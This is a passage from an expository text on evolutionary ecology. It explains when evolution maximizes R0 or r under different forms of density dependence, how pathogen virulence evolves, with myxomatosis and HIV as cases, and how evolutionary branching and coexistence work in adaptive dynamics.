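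The model can also lose its optimization principle if adults compete for breeding places while juveniles separately compete for food. The ranking of the two types could then depend on which kind of crowding is worse. The type that matures at 5 can survive a fourfold cut in births, which would eliminate the type that matures at 2.4. If births are not cut but the juvenile death rate rises by 0.4, the type that matures at 2.4 survives and the type that matures at 5 is eliminated.

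### Adult mortality and age at maturity

Biologists often test life-history theory by comparing species, for example by checking whether those with higher adult mortality mature earlier. Metz and colleagues derived the pattern that such a comparison should reveal under six kinds of crowding. Applying their formulas to two species shows how much the patterns differ. Both species have a juvenile death rate of 0.25 in an empty habitat, but their adult death rates there are 0.25 and 0.5. In each cell, the first number belongs to the species with the lower rate:

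| Effect of crowding | Adult death rate in the field | Age at maturity in an uncrowded laboratory | Age at maturity in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds deaths at all ages | 0.48, 0.64 | 3.1, 3.6 | 3.1, 3.6 |
| Adds adult deaths | 1.15, 1.15 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Divides births by a common factor | 0.25, 0.5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Delays maturity by a fixed time | 0.25, 0.5 | 5, 5 | 11.1, 8.3 |
| Multiplies the juvenile period by a common factor | 0.25, 0.5 | 2.4, 3.2 | 6.9, 5.9 |
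| Adds juvenile deaths | 0.25, 0.5 | 2.4, 3.2 | 2.4, 3.2 |

Of two species, the one with higher adult mortality in the field may mature later, earlier or at the same age as the other, depending on the kind of crowding. When crowding adds adult deaths, adult mortality rises to the same level in both species, so it has no relation to age at maturity.

Laboratory and field measurements can even show opposite trends. When crowding multiplies the juvenile period, the species with the higher adult death rate matures later in the laboratory but earlier in the field. It evolves a longer basic juvenile period, but it also creates less crowding, so crowding lengthens that period less in the field. Both measurements are accurate, but a biologist who combined laboratory ages with field mortality would report the wrong relation between mortality and age at maturity.

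Knowing the optimization principle is not enough to predict the field pattern either. Evolution maximizes R0 under three of these kinds of crowding (added adult deaths, fewer births and a fixed delay), but each produces a different field pattern. Multiplying the juvenile period and adding juvenile deaths share another principle but produce opposite field patterns. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes, unrelated population dynamical details*, conclude that an optimization principle is technically helpful but generally has "no further biological relevance". That conclusion fits this model, where the principle helps to find the ESS but the form of crowding determines the field pattern.

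The same model can predict the response to a new source of deaths. *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality* (Diaz Pauli, Mach and colleagues, 2026) explains that fisheries biologists generally expect fishing to favour earlier maturity, even if it takes fish of all sizes equally. Suppose fishing adds 0.1 to the death rate at every age, so that both death rates in an empty habitat rise from 0.25 to 0.35. If crowding cuts births, the evolved age at maturity falls from 5 to 3.9, as expected. If crowding kills all ages equally, the age stays at 3.1, because each death from fishing replaces a death from crowding. If crowding kills only juveniles, the age rises from 2.4 to 2.7, because fishing thins the population so much that the total juvenile death rate falls and waiting to mature becomes safer.

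The same point matters in a long dispute about ageing. The biologist George Williams proposed that high adult death rates should lead to faster ageing. Later theorists objected that extra deaths from outside causes, such as predators or accidents, don't affect how fast ageing evolves if they are equally likely at all ages. Their objection assumes that evolution maximizes r, which such deaths lower by the same amount for every type. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, modelled organisms that divide their resources between growth, repair and reproduction. Outside deaths affected ageing, adult size and age at maturity when crowding reduced fertility or juvenile survival, but not when it reduced survival at all ages. The objection is therefore correct for one form of crowding but does not refute Williams in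 general. According to *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, crowding that reduces the survival of older individuals can even reverse the effect Williams predicted.

### Reading the answer from a life cycle

Many organisms pass through more stages than juvenile and adult, and crowding may affect several of them. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2012), in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories*, looked for optimization principles in diagrams that connect the stages of a life cycle with arrows. One of their examples is a perennial plant that Takada and Nakajima had studied in 1996. In a given year, a seedling becomes a juvenile with probability s21, and a juvenile becomes a flowering plant with probability s32. Juveniles and flowering plants remain in their stage with probabilities s22 and s33. Each flowering plant produces f13 seedlings from seed and f23 juveniles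 from offshoots, and plants that make more of one make less of the other. A type can grow when

f13·s21·s32 + f23·s32 > (1 − s22)(1 − s33).

The left side adds two loops through the life cycle, one through seeds and one through offshoots.

In Takada and Nakajima's version, crowding reduces both the number of seedlings and their survival. Both reductions affect the seed loop, so only their product, c, matters, and the condition for growth becomes

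c·f13·s21·s32 > (1 − s22)(1 − s33) − f23·s32.

If only f13 and f23 evolve, evolution maximizes f13 divided by the right-hand side. This is an instance of a general rule. If the test for growth has the form

g1(X)·e1(E) + g2(X)·e2(E) > 0,

where e1 is positive and g2 is never zero, then g1/|g2| is an optimization principle.

For example, two types of the plant might both have s21 = 0.3, s32 = 0.5 and s22 = s33 = 0.3, but the seedy type has f13 = 100 and f23 = 0.5, while the offshoot type has f13 = 60 and f23 = 0.8. In an empty habitat, R0 is about 31 for the seedy type and about 19 for the offshoot type. But the offshoot type wins because it can persist when c is as low as 0.010, while the seedy type needs c to be at least 0.016. If crowding instead cut seedlings and offshoots by the same factor, evolution would maximize R0 and the seedy type would win.

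A third possibility is that seedlings crowd only other seedlings, and offshoots crowd only other offshoots. A population that reproduces mainly by seed then crowds its seedlings but leaves room for offshoots, while one that reproduces mainly by offshoots does the reverse. Because the two kinds of crowding can change separately, there is no longer an optimization principle.

Rueffler and colleagues also generalize the conditions for r and R0. If crowding multiplies every survival and reproduction arrow in the diagram by the same factor, evolution maximizes the population's yearly growth factor, e^r. For R0, they consider life cycles with stages that no individual can skip. In a plant whose seeds are buried at several depths, for instance, every individual must be a fresh seed and later a seedling. The plant's R0 is the chance that a seed becomes a seedling times the average number of seeds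 a seedling eventually produces. If crowding affects only what happens in the soil and evolution changes only what happens above it, evolution maximizes the average number of seeds per seedling.

Rueffler and colleagues list sixteen ways to split the test for growth into suitable parts, and they leave open whether the list is complete. They suggest that life cycles with an optimization principle may be the exception because the requirements are so intricate. Their results still give field biologists something definite to check: which arrows the evolving traits affect and which ones crowding affects.

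### What field studies measure

*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* describes lifetime reproductive success, the number of offspring an individual has over its life, as one of the most widely used proxies for fitness. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, notes the objection that this number ignores when the offspring are born and whether the population is growing. Some biologists therefore calculate an individual growth rate, which, like r, gives more weight to early offspring.

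Alif, Dunning and colleagues (2022), in *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, compared these measures in house sparrows on the island of Lundy, where researchers had recorded nearly every bird for about twenty years. They used the family tree to estimate how many copies of each founder's genes remained in 2018. Both measures predicted this number only when calculated from offspring that had survived to breed, and neither predicted it strongly. With only 42 surviving lineages, the data did not show that either measure was better.

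Alif and colleagues repeat the usual advice to use individual growth rate in growing populations and lifetime reproductive success in stable or declining ones. This advice is incomplete as a guide to long-term evolution, because selection can favour different traits in two stable populations if crowding acts differently in each. This matters less for measuring current selection, because the sparrows' records already include the effects of crowding.

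The salmon study by Breck and colleagues uses both r and R0 to predict age and length at maturity. For Chinook salmon in Lake Michigan, maximizing R0 gives an age at maturity of 3.1 years and a length of 739 millimetres, while maximizing r gives 1.8 years and 472 millimetres. From 1991 to 2008, the average age of maturing females was mostly between 2.4 and 3.0 years, which is closer to the prediction from R0. About 1 percent of wild eggs yield a young fish that reaches the lake, compared with about 80 percent of hatchery eggs. This difference does not affect the age that maximizes R0, but it would lower the age that maximizes r to 0.9 years. Hatchery fish mature at about the same age as wild ones, as maximizing R0 predicts.

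This evidence favours R0 over r for these salmon, but it does not explain why R0 works. In the model, each female leaves 5.4 daughters, so the population would grow more than fivefold every generation. Something the model leaves out must prevent this growth. If crowding kills the same share of every type's eggs or young in the streams, R0 is the right measure. If crowding acts in the lake, where late-maturing fish spend longer, the good fit may be a coincidence. The hatchery comparison is also weaker than it looks, because hatchery fish would mature earlier only after enough generations to evolve.

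Theorists can avoid choosing a reference environment by calculating a mutant's R0 in the resident's environment. Avila and Lehmann do this in *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules* to study how sharing food between generations affects ageing. They require each resident type to have an R0 of 1 but do not specify in general how residents affect births and deaths, so their conditions for an uninvadable life history cover many forms of crowding.

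Experiments can include crowding without assuming what form it takes. Diaz Pauli and colleagues kept nine laboratory populations of guppies for ten years. In two periods of about three years each, they regularly removed large fish from three populations, small fish from another three, and fish of any size from the rest. The guppies lived in mixed-age groups, bred repeatedly, shared a limited food supply and sometimes ate one another's young. Populations that lost their large fish evolved earlier maturity and higher fecundity. Earlier experiments in which fish could breed only once also found earlier maturity but led to the opposite conclusion about fecundity. Simplifying the life cycle can therefore change the result. But the experimenters did not vary crowding independently of fishing, so the results do not show which births and deaths crowding changed.

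*The effects of asymmetric competition on the life history of Trinidadian guppies* draws on experiments that changed the density of guppies in natural streams and artificial ponds. Growth, survival and reproduction depended on both the number of fish and their average length. A model that describes crowding by density alone would therefore miss part of the feedback in these streams. An optimization principle could still exist if number and length combined into one measure of crowding that affected all types in the same direction. Researchers could test this by comparing types of guppy across the same range of densities and lengths.

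## Disease virulence: a full test of R0 maximization

For a pathogen, an infected host counts as an individual and each new infection as an offspring. The textbook claim that pathogens evolve to maximize R0 refers to the value of R0 in one reference environment, a host population otherwise free of the disease.

The claim replaced biologists' long-held view that diseases become harmless with time because a pathogen that kills its host destroys its own resource. Lion and Metz trace the change to work in the early 1980s by Roy Anderson, Robert May and Paul Ewald, who argued that selection can favour harming the host if this helps the pathogen in another way, such as by making it more infectious. Virulence here means the rate at which the disease kills infected hosts.

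### Why the claim holds in the standard model

The standard model divides hosts into susceptible, infected and recovered ones, and recovery from any strain gives immunity to all strains. An infected host infects others at rate βS, where S is the density of susceptible hosts and β is the strain's transmission rate. The infection ends when the host dies of the disease (at rate α, the virulence), dies of something else (at rate μ) or recovers (at rate γ). It therefore lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average and causes

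R = βS/(μ + α + γ)

new infections. R0 is the value of R when S equals S0, the density before the disease arrives.

A mutant strain meets fewer susceptible hosts than that, because the resident strain has already infected many. The resident just replaces itself, so R = 1, and the density it leaves is

Ŝ = (μ + α + γ)/β = S0/R0(X).

At this density, a mutant Y causes R0(Y)/R0(X) new infections per infected host, so it can invade exactly when its R0 is higher than the resident's. In the theorem's notation, ψ is ln R0 and φ is ln(S/S0). Each successful mutant lowers the density of susceptible hosts, so maximizing R0 is the same as minimizing that density, which is the R-star rule with hosts in place of food.

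If virulence brought no benefit, the mildest strain would have the highest R0, but if transmission rises with virulence with diminishing returns, R0 peaks at an intermediate virulence. *Darwin review*, a survey of human pathogens, states that the strain with the highest R0 eventually outcompetes the others, on the main condition that cross-immunity is perfect. Lion and Metz add that a strain with a lower R0 can spread for a while if it grows faster.

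Dieckmann (2002), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Pathogen-Host Interactions*, adds that one can take the ratio R0(Y)/R0(X) for granted only if the rates at which infected hosts transmit the disease, recover and die do not depend on the number of hosts. Dieckmann thinks this implausible for most diseases, because something must limit the hosts when the disease is absent, and crowding often does so by raising death rates. A theorist can leave out the effect of crowding by assuming that the disease alone limits the hosts, or that their total number is constant. The first assumption is at best roughly true of very severe diseases, and the second of very mild ones.

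### Four kinds of crowding

Gyllenberg and colleagues compare four models that differ only in how crowding limits the hosts. Infected hosts neither recover nor breed. Without crowding, healthy hosts give birth at rate b0 and die at rate d0. The strength of crowding is κ. One can picture crowding as fights between hosts. In the second and third models, only healthy hosts start fights, but the fights also harm infected hosts.

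Gyllenberg and colleagues leave the trade-off between transmission and virulence open. Suppose that β = 4√α, with b0 = 3, d0 = 1 and κ = 1. If infected hosts die of other causes at rate m, a strain's R is then proportional to √α/(α + m), which peaks at α = m. The best virulence therefore equals the death rate from all other causes, and the four models give these results (I is the density of infected hosts):

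| Effect of crowding | New infections per infected host, R | α that maximizes R0 | α that evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lowers births by κ(S + I) | βS/(α + d0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Raises deaths by κS | βS/(α + d0 + κS) | 3 | 1.64 |
| 3. Raises deaths by κS² | βS/(α + d0 + κS²) | 3 | 1.33 |
| 4. Raises deaths by κ(S + I) | βS/(α + d0 + κ(S + I)) | 3 | 1.89 |

In the first model, crowding does not affect infected hosts, and evolution maximizes R0.

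The second model has an optimization principle other than R0 maximization. Before the disease arrives, births balance deaths at S0 = 2. Hosts then die at rate 1 + 2 = 3, so R0 is 8√α/(α + 3), which peaks at α = 3. But a resident strain with this virulence reduces the density of susceptible hosts to 0.67. Fights become rarer, and infected hosts die from causes other than the disease at a rate of only 1.67. Because they would now live longer without the disease, virulence shortens infections more. A mutant with α = 1.64 causes 1.04 new infections per infected host and spreads, although its R0 of 2.21 is lower than the resident's 2.31. When the strains swap roles, the more virulent one causes only 0.96 new infections per infected host and dies out.

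Setting R = 1 in the second model gives Ŝ = (α + d0)/(β − κ). A higher S helps every strain, so evolution minimizes Ŝ, and the optimization principle is

ψ = −(α + d0)/(β − κ).

With the numbers above, Ŝ is lowest at about 0.64, where α is 1.64. Maximizing R0 therefore overestimates the evolved virulence by more than 80 percent, even though the feedback is one-dimensional and monotone.

In the third model, a single number S still describes the environment, but its effect is not monotone, because more susceptible hosts mean both more chances to infect and more fights. Since an optimization principle must work under every constraint, we can test it on two strains off the curve β = 4√α. A mild strain with α = 0.04 and β = 2.1 grows only when S is between 0.8 and 1.3. A harsher strain with α = 1.7 and β = 3.35 grows only when S is between 1.35 and 2. The mild strain leaves S at 0.8 and the harsher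 one at 1.35, so neither can invade the other, and no function ψ can rank them.

This failure occurs only with a strain like the mild one, which cannot start an epidemic from a few cases because S is 1.41 in the uninfected population. Among strains that can, the one that leaves the fewest susceptible hosts still wins.

In the fourth model, infected hosts also add to crowding, so a strain's growth depends on both S and the total number of hosts. A rise in S increases every strain's R in the same proportion. A rise in the total number of hosts shortens all infections, but it reduces R proportionally more for mild strains because their infections last longer. The two variables therefore cannot combine into one measure of quality that works for every strain. Evolution still reaches an ESS in the example, at α = 1.89, but finding it requires the full ESS calculation.

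### Complications of real diseases

Lion and Metz also worked out how the evolved virulence compares with the R0 maximum when a disease has one of the features that add dimensions to the feedback:

| Feature | Evolved virulence compared with the R0 maximum |
|---|---|
| Crowding raises host deaths | Lower, if the disease thins the host population |
| Several strains compete for the same host | Typically higher |
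| Recovery gives only partial immunity to other strains | The same at first, but the pathogen may then split into mild and virulent strains |
| Infected parents also pass the disease to their young | Lower |
| Hosts differ from one another | Depends on the differences; often between the best values for each kind of host |
| Infection passes mostly between neighbours | Usually lower |

Competition for hosts is easiest to study when a second strain can take over a host from the first. Let p be the chance that the mutant Y ousts the resident X from a host, and q the chance of the reverse. Then

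R(Y|E) = β(Y) × (S + pI) / [μ + α(Y) + γ + qβ(X)I].

The numerator contains the hosts the mutant can infect, including those that already carry the resident. The denominator contains the rate at which the mutant loses hosts, including losses to the resident. A strain that may soon lose its host to a rival gains less by keeping that host alive, so selection favours higher virulence. Suppose again that β = 4√α, that μ + γ = 1, and that p and q do not depend on virulence. R0 is then highest at α = 1, but virulence evolves to 1.5 if the resident takes over hosts at a rate of 0.5. It evolves even higher if more virulent strains are better at taking over hosts. Lion and Metz note that some experiments with malaria support the prediction that such competition favours higher virulence.

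Calculating R0 does not reveal this problem. In the second, third and fourth models of crowding, the virulence that maximizes R0 depends on the density of hosts before the disease arrived, which might make a careful researcher suspicious. Here it does not depend on that density, because R0 is calculated for a population with no rival strains to take over a host.

For a disease that also passes from parent to young,

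R(Y|E) = [β(Y)S + εb(Y,N)] / [μ + α(Y) + γ],

where b is the birth rate of infected hosts, which depends on the total host density N, and ε is the chance that a newborn catches the disease from its parent. Once the disease is common, susceptible hosts are scarce. If the disease has also thinned the population, the remaining hosts have more young. Births then account for a larger share of new infections than they would in an uninfected population. Since only a living host can give birth, milder strains do better than their R0 would suggest.

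Some diseases avoid these complications. A pathogen that must alternate between two host species, such as a mosquito and a mammal, depends on the density of susceptible hosts in each. But only the product of the two densities matters, as with the two survival chances in the perennial plant, so evolution maximizes R0. Evolution also maximizes R0 if hosts differ only in how easily they catch the disease, provided those differences do not depend on the pathogen's evolving traits.

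### When R0 is close enough

R0 can still be a useful approximation. Lion and Metz show why with a graph of transmission β against virulence α. The best virulence is the value of α where a straight line drawn from −m on the horizontal axis just touches the curve. Here m is the rate at which infections end for reasons other than the disease killing the host. Environmental feedback changes m and so moves the line's starting point. A small move shifts the point of contact a long way if the curve is nearly straight, but only slightly if the curve bends sharply, because the line still touches it near the bend.

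For small changes in m, the shift in virulence is inversely proportional to the curvature. With β = 4√α, raising m by 0.1 raises the best virulence by 0.1. If the curve had the same height and slope at that point but ten times the curvature, the best virulence would rise by only 0.01.

This is a good argument for using R0 as a first estimate where measurements show a sharply bent trade-off. However, it covers only weak feedback that changes how long infections last, and it concerns the average virulence, not the number of strains. Under partial cross-immunity, virulence can evolve exactly to the R0 maximum, and the pathogen can then split into several strains. Lion and Metz say that how to recognize diseases with a workable approximate principle is still an open question.

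### Myxomatosis in Australian rabbits

The textbook case of virulence evolution began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to control its wild rabbits. The virus came from South America, where it causes only a mild skin disease in its natural host. Mosquitoes and fleas carry it from one rabbit's skin to another's. The released strain killed about 99.8 percent of infected rabbits, usually within 10 to 12 days, which left little time for transmission. Slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though Australia kept releasing virulent virus, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*.

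Researchers measured virulence by infecting laboratory rabbits and sorting the strains into five grades. Grade I strains kill essentially all rabbits, grade III strains kill 70 to 95 percent, and grade V strains kill fewer than half. For about three decades most field strains were grade III, so the virus became milder but remained very dangerous.

R0 calculations partly explain this outcome. Anderson and May assumed that virulence affected recovery but not transmission, and their R0 peaked at too low a virulence. In 1987 Eduardo Massad added a measured relation between transmission and virulence, and the peak moved closer to the strains found between 1975 and 1981. Lion and Metz reanalysed the data and found that the relation between virulence and recovery hardly mattered. The transmission curve was so strongly bent that even a full ESS calculation should give a result close to the R0 maximum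 if feedback affected only the length of infections.

The fit has a weakness, though. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) note that grade IV strains transmitted best in experiments on ordinary laboratory rabbits, yet grade III was the most common in the field. They suggest that wild rabbits were already evolving resistance in the 1950s. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* describes tests in which a standard strain killed a smaller share of wild rabbits after each yearly outbreak. So even while R0 still seemed to predict the outcome, the population had begun to differ from the uninfected one used to define R0.

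In a second phase, virulence rose again. Rabbits that control the virus quickly are poor sources of infection, so resistance can favour strains that would be too deadly in susceptible rabbits. By the 1990s, some strains caused the immune system to collapse and killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. The same strains killed about half or fewer of the wild rabbits they infected at the time. Lion and Metz attribute this phase to two-dimensional feedback, because susceptible and resistant rabbits are separate resources for the virus. They conclude that if evolution maximized R0 at all, it did so only temporarily.

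This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the two feedback variables. Host evolution also complicates the test. Dieckmann points out that when pathogen and host evolve together, each keeps changing the other's environment, so no score of the pathogen's traits alone can predict the outcome.

Newer samples do not show the virus settling on one best virulence. Kerr and colleagues tested 14 strains collected between 2012 and 2015, ranging from grade I to grade V. One strain was grade III in one line of laboratory rabbits and grade V in a partly resistant line. Such variety would be expected if several strains can coexist. Differences between regions or a weaker link between virulence and transmission could also explain it, as Kerr and colleagues point out. They also warn against comparing the new grades with the old ones, because many rabbits now die with bacteria spreading unchecked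 through their bodies, which the original virus did not cause.

Evidence from HIV has a different weakness. In 2007 Christophe Fraser and co-workers found that the average amount of virus in infected people's blood was close to the level that maximizes R0. But Lion and Metz note that the data came from 1982 to 1993, when people had already changed their behaviour in response to the epidemic. The researchers therefore probably calculated R in the current environment rather than R0, like the biologist who measured the food in a chemostat whose microbes had already reached their ESS. Because HIV evolves much faster than its epidemic unfolds, the virus may stay close to an optimum that moves as conditions change. To predict how it would respond to widespread treatment, we would need to know how treatment changes those conditions.

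## Several feedback variables: coexistence and evolutionary branching

A pathogen can circulate as several lasting strains only if more than one environmental variable decides which strains grow. The reason lies in counting equations. An established type neither grows nor declines in the long run, so each of k coexisting types X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ adds one condition:

ρ(X₁|E) = 0, ρ(X₂|E) = 0, …, ρ(Xₖ|E) = 0.

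If n feedback variables describe the environment, these are k equations in n unknowns, which normally have no solution when k is larger than n. At most n types can therefore coexist, so with one variable only one type can last. Ecologists first stated this limit for species that compete for resources. Simon Levin extended it in 1970 to every kind of feedback variable, including predators and parasites.

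Kisdi and Geritz (2016), in *Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms*, use the example of a pathogen whose hosts also have a predator. A strain with virulence α grows at the rate

ρ(α|S,P) = β(α)S − (α + μ + ν) − [c + h(α)]P,

where S is the density of susceptible hosts and P the density of predators. Infected hosts die of other causes at rate μ and recover at rate ν. Predators catch healthy hosts at rate c and infected hosts at the higher rate c + h(α), because illness makes them easier prey. On a chart of S against P, the conditions that hold one strain steady form a straight line. The lines of two strains cross at a single point, where both hold steady. A third strain could join them only if its line happened to pass through exactly the same point.

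Such coincidences are possible in theory. For example, identical species could share a habitat indefinitely if chance never eliminated one of them. But *Competitive exclusion and evolution* argues that competition makes species equal in this way only under very restrictive conditions. Rohr and Loeuille at one point give a lower limit of fewer than n types, which is too strict because Tilman's two diatoms coexisted on two nutrients.

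The bound does not guarantee that n types will coexist, and similar types coexist only under a narrow range of conditions. *Continuous coexistence or limiting similarity* (Barabás, Pigolotti and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two species that each limit their own growth with strength 1 and the other's with strength a. Both persist if the ratio of their growth rates lies between a and 1/a. For a = 0.5, one species can grow up to twice as fast as the other without excluding it. For a = 0.9 the permitted advantage is about 11 percent, and for a = 0.99 about 1 percent. *Competitive Exclusion and Limiting Similarity* (Meszéna, Gyllenberg and colleagues, 2005) proves, without assuming a particular model, that the range of conditions allowing coexistence shrinks to nothing as types become alike.

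Counting resources sometimes sets no limit on how many types can coexist. If animals eat seeds from a continuous range of sizes, each size is a separate resource, so there are infinitely many resources, as Szabó and Meszéna (2006) point out.

### Evolving towards a fitness minimum

Several types can coexist when there are several feedback variables, but a population of one type must first give rise to a second. With small mutations, this can happen through evolutionary branching, in which selection moves the population to a particular trait value and then splits it into two types there.

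The standard example is a competition model that Doebeli and Ispolatov (2012) describe in *Symmetric competition as a general model for single-species adaptive dynamics*. One can picture birds whose beak size determines which seeds they eat. The trait X is the difference between a bird's beak and the beak that suits the most plentiful seeds. K(X) is the carrying capacity, the number of birds of type X that the habitat supports when no other type is present. The function a(Y − X) gives the strength of competition between types Y and X, compared with competition within one type. A resident population settles at K(X), so a rare mutant has invasion fitness

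s(Y|X) = 1 − a(Y − X)K(X)/K(Y).

Let both functions be bell curves, with width (standard deviation) 1 for the carrying capacity and 0.5 for competition:

K(X) = exp(−X²/2) and a(Y − X) = exp[−2(Y − X)²].

The habitat then supports the most birds at X = 0, and birds compete less the more their beaks differ. Substituting these functions into the formula shows that a mutant can invade exactly when (Y − X)(3Y − 5X) is positive. If the resident's trait value X is positive, a mutant can invade if its value Y is below X or above 5X/3. Small mutations therefore move the population towards 0, and by symmetry the same happens when X is negative.

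Between X and 5X/3 the fitness landscape has a valley, whose lowest point is at 4X/3. Its position changes as the population evolves:

| Resident | Fitness of a mutant 0.1 lower | Fitness of a mutant 0.1 higher | Bottom of the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.072 | −0.046 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | +0.044 | −0.015 | 0.4 |
| 0 | +0.015 | +0.015 | 0 |

At every step the population climbs the side of the fitness valley, but the valley moves in the same direction, and faster. When the resident reaches 0, it is at the bottom of the valley, and every mutant can invade. A mutant at 0.1, for example, has a carrying capacity about 0.5 percent lower than the resident's but faces about 2 percent less competition.

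While the population consists of one type, the small mutations that spread always raise K, so evolution looks like hill-climbing on a fixed landscape. Doebeli and Ispolatov prove that every model with one trait and a smooth invasion fitness can be rewritten in this form, with suitable functions in place of K and a. Such models therefore have a fixed function that predicts the direction of small evolutionary steps, even when they have no optimization principle. Here K is not an optimization principle, because it is higher at 0 than at 0.1, yet 0.1 can invade 0. K would be one if all types competed equally, because a would then always equal 1 and the type with the higher K would always win.

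### Separate conditions for approach and resistance

Two second derivatives of invasion fitness determine what happens near a singular strategy X*. They are s_YY, taken with respect to the mutant's trait Y, and s_XX, taken with respect to the resident's trait X, both evaluated at Y = X = X*.

As before, X* resists nearby mutants if s_YY < 0 and attracts populations if the selection gradient G slopes downwards there. That slope is s_XY + s_YY, where s_XY is the mixed derivative. Because s(X|X) is zero for every X, the combination s_XX + 2s_XY + s_YY must also be zero. Eliminating s_XY gives a slope of (s_YY − s_XX)/2, so the condition for approach is

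s_XX > s_YY.

A positive s_YY violates the first condition but not necessarily the second. Geritz and colleagues add two further properties, and the competition model has values of s_YY = 3 and s_XX = 5:

| Property of the singular strategy | Condition | Competition model |
|---|---|---|
| Resists invasion by nearby mutants | s_YY < 0 | No |
| Attracts populations | s_XX > s_YY | Yes |
| Can invade nearby residents when rare | s_XX > 0 | Yes |
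| Has pairs of nearby types that can coexist | s_XX + s_YY > 0 | Yes |

Singular strategies fall into eight kinds, depending on the signs of the two derivatives and on which is larger in absolute value. A branching point attracts populations but does not resist invasion. Some singular strategies attract populations and resist invasion but cannot invade neighbouring strategies when rare. A population can approach these only from one side, through ever smaller steps.

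An optimization principle removes most of this variety because it makes the two curvatures equal and opposite, as Metz and Geritz show. The condition for approach becomes −s_YY > s_YY, or s_YY < 0, which is also the condition for resistance, so these models have no branching points. The sum s_XX + s_YY is zero, which puts these models on the border between models where nearby types can coexist and models where they cannot.

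For competition of width σa and a carrying capacity of width σK, the curvatures at 0 are

s_YY = 1/σa² − 1/σK² and s_XX = 1/σa² + 1/σK².

Their difference, s_XX − s_YY = 2/σK², is always positive, so populations evolve toward 0 however wide competition is. A population at 0 resists invasion only if σa is larger than σK, so branching occurs when competition is narrower than the carrying capacity. If competition had a width of 2 instead of 0.5, s_YY would be −0.75, a mutant at 0.1 would have a fitness of about −0.004, and evolution would end at 0. K peaks at the same trait value in both cases, so a biologist could not predict from K alone which population would split.

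### How the population splits

In the competition model, two types on the same side of 0 can coexist if one trait value is more than 5/3 times the other. Suppose mutations change the trait by 0.1. A mutant at 0.2 replaces a resident at 0.3, because the ratio is 1.5. The next mutant, at 0.1, can invade the resident at 0.2 but cannot eliminate it, because the ratio is 2. The population therefore contains two types before it reaches the branching point.

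Together the two types create a new environment. A mutant at 0.15, halfway between them, declines at a rate of 0.004. Mutants at 0 and at 0.3, just outside the pair, both grow at a rate of 0.029. If the mutant at 0 invades, the type at 0.1 disappears, leaving types at 0 and 0.2. Geritz and colleagues show that near every branching point, only mutants outside the pair can invade and the type in the middle then disappears, so each invasion leaves the remaining two types further apart. Near a singular strategy that attracts populations and resists invasion, mutants between the two types invade instead, so the pair converges and the population eventually returns to a single type.

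The divergence slows as the types move into poorer parts of the habitat. When they are at −z and z, the selection gradient on the upper type is

G = 8z × e/(1 + e) − z, with e = exp(−8z²).

The first term is the gain from moving away from the other type, and the second is the loss from a lower carrying capacity. They balance when e = 1/7, which gives z ≈ 0.49. The two types therefore settle near −0.49 and 0.49.

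Both types eventually leave these trait values, because the curvature of the fitness landscape at each is about +1.3. Each type has again evolved to a fitness minimum and can split in turn.

### Where the splitting ends

This model sets no limit on the number of types that can coexist. A mutant's growth depends on how many birds have each beak size, which is a whole curve, so the feedback has infinitely many dimensions. With exact bell curves, even a continuous range of types can coexist. Their numbers follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.75, because this variance and that of competition, 0.25, must add up to the carrying capacity's variance of 1. Jonathan Roughgarden published such a solution in 1979. Barabás and colleagues explain that arbitrarily small changes to the curves can destroy it, and they conclude that real communities should consist of separate types.

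When the feedback has few dimensions, the splitting soon stops. In Howard Levene's classic model, young organisms scatter at random over several habitats, and each habitat later contributes a fixed share of the adults. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism in temporally and spatially heterogeneous environments* (Svardal, Rueffler and Hermisson, 2014) extends the model to conditions that vary in time as well as space. In an example with two equally large habitats, the best trait values are −d and d, and survival falls off from each as a bell curve of width σ. The two feedback variables are the residents' average survival in each habitat, because a mutant does well wherever the residents survive poorly.

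Selection moves a single type to 0, the compromise between the habitats. The curvature there is s_YY = d²/σ⁴ − 1/σ², so the population splits if d is larger than σ. With d = 1.5 and σ = 1, it evolves into two specialists at about −1.46 and 1.46. Each is at a fitness maximum, and no third type can invade. According to the earlier work that Svardal and colleagues review, variation in time alone leads to branching only if enough individuals survive from one generation to the next, for example as long-lived adults or dormant seeds.

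Kisdi and Geritz call a community saturated when it contains as many types as it has feedback variables. In such a community, no type can split again. The conditions for evolution to approach the community and for the community to resist invasion by small mutations also coincide. The same is true in models with an optimization principle, where a single type saturates the community. If no small mutation can invade a saturated community, evolution returns to it after a small disturbance, regardless of which type mutates faster.

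With two feedback variables, therefore, at most two strains of the pathogen can coexist. Kisdi and Geritz set β(α) = α^0.15 and h(α) = 1 − e^(−α), with μ = 1, ν = 0.1 and c = 2. Solving their equations gives an uninvadable pair with virulences of about 0.62 and 5.1. These values do not depend on the hosts' birth rate or on what else the predators eat, because the two strains alone determine S and P, at the point where the strains' lines cross.

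This resembles optimization, but pessimization has no counterpart here. Susceptible hosts and predators both become more common if the mild strain evolves towards 0.62 while the severe one stays fixed, and both become rarer if the severe strain evolves towards 5.1 while the mild one stays fixed. Evolution of the pair neither minimizes nor maximizes either variable.

Whether the pair can arise still depends on the rest of the food web. When the predators have no other prey, one strain can branch into two, which then evolve to this pair. If the predators catch another prey species at a moderate rate, the branching point disappears, although the pair remains stable once both strains are present. At a higher rate, the pair cannot persist, and two strains that start out together evolve until the milder one dies out. Two types coexisting in nature are therefore not enough evidence that one population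 branched.

### What evolution still maximizes

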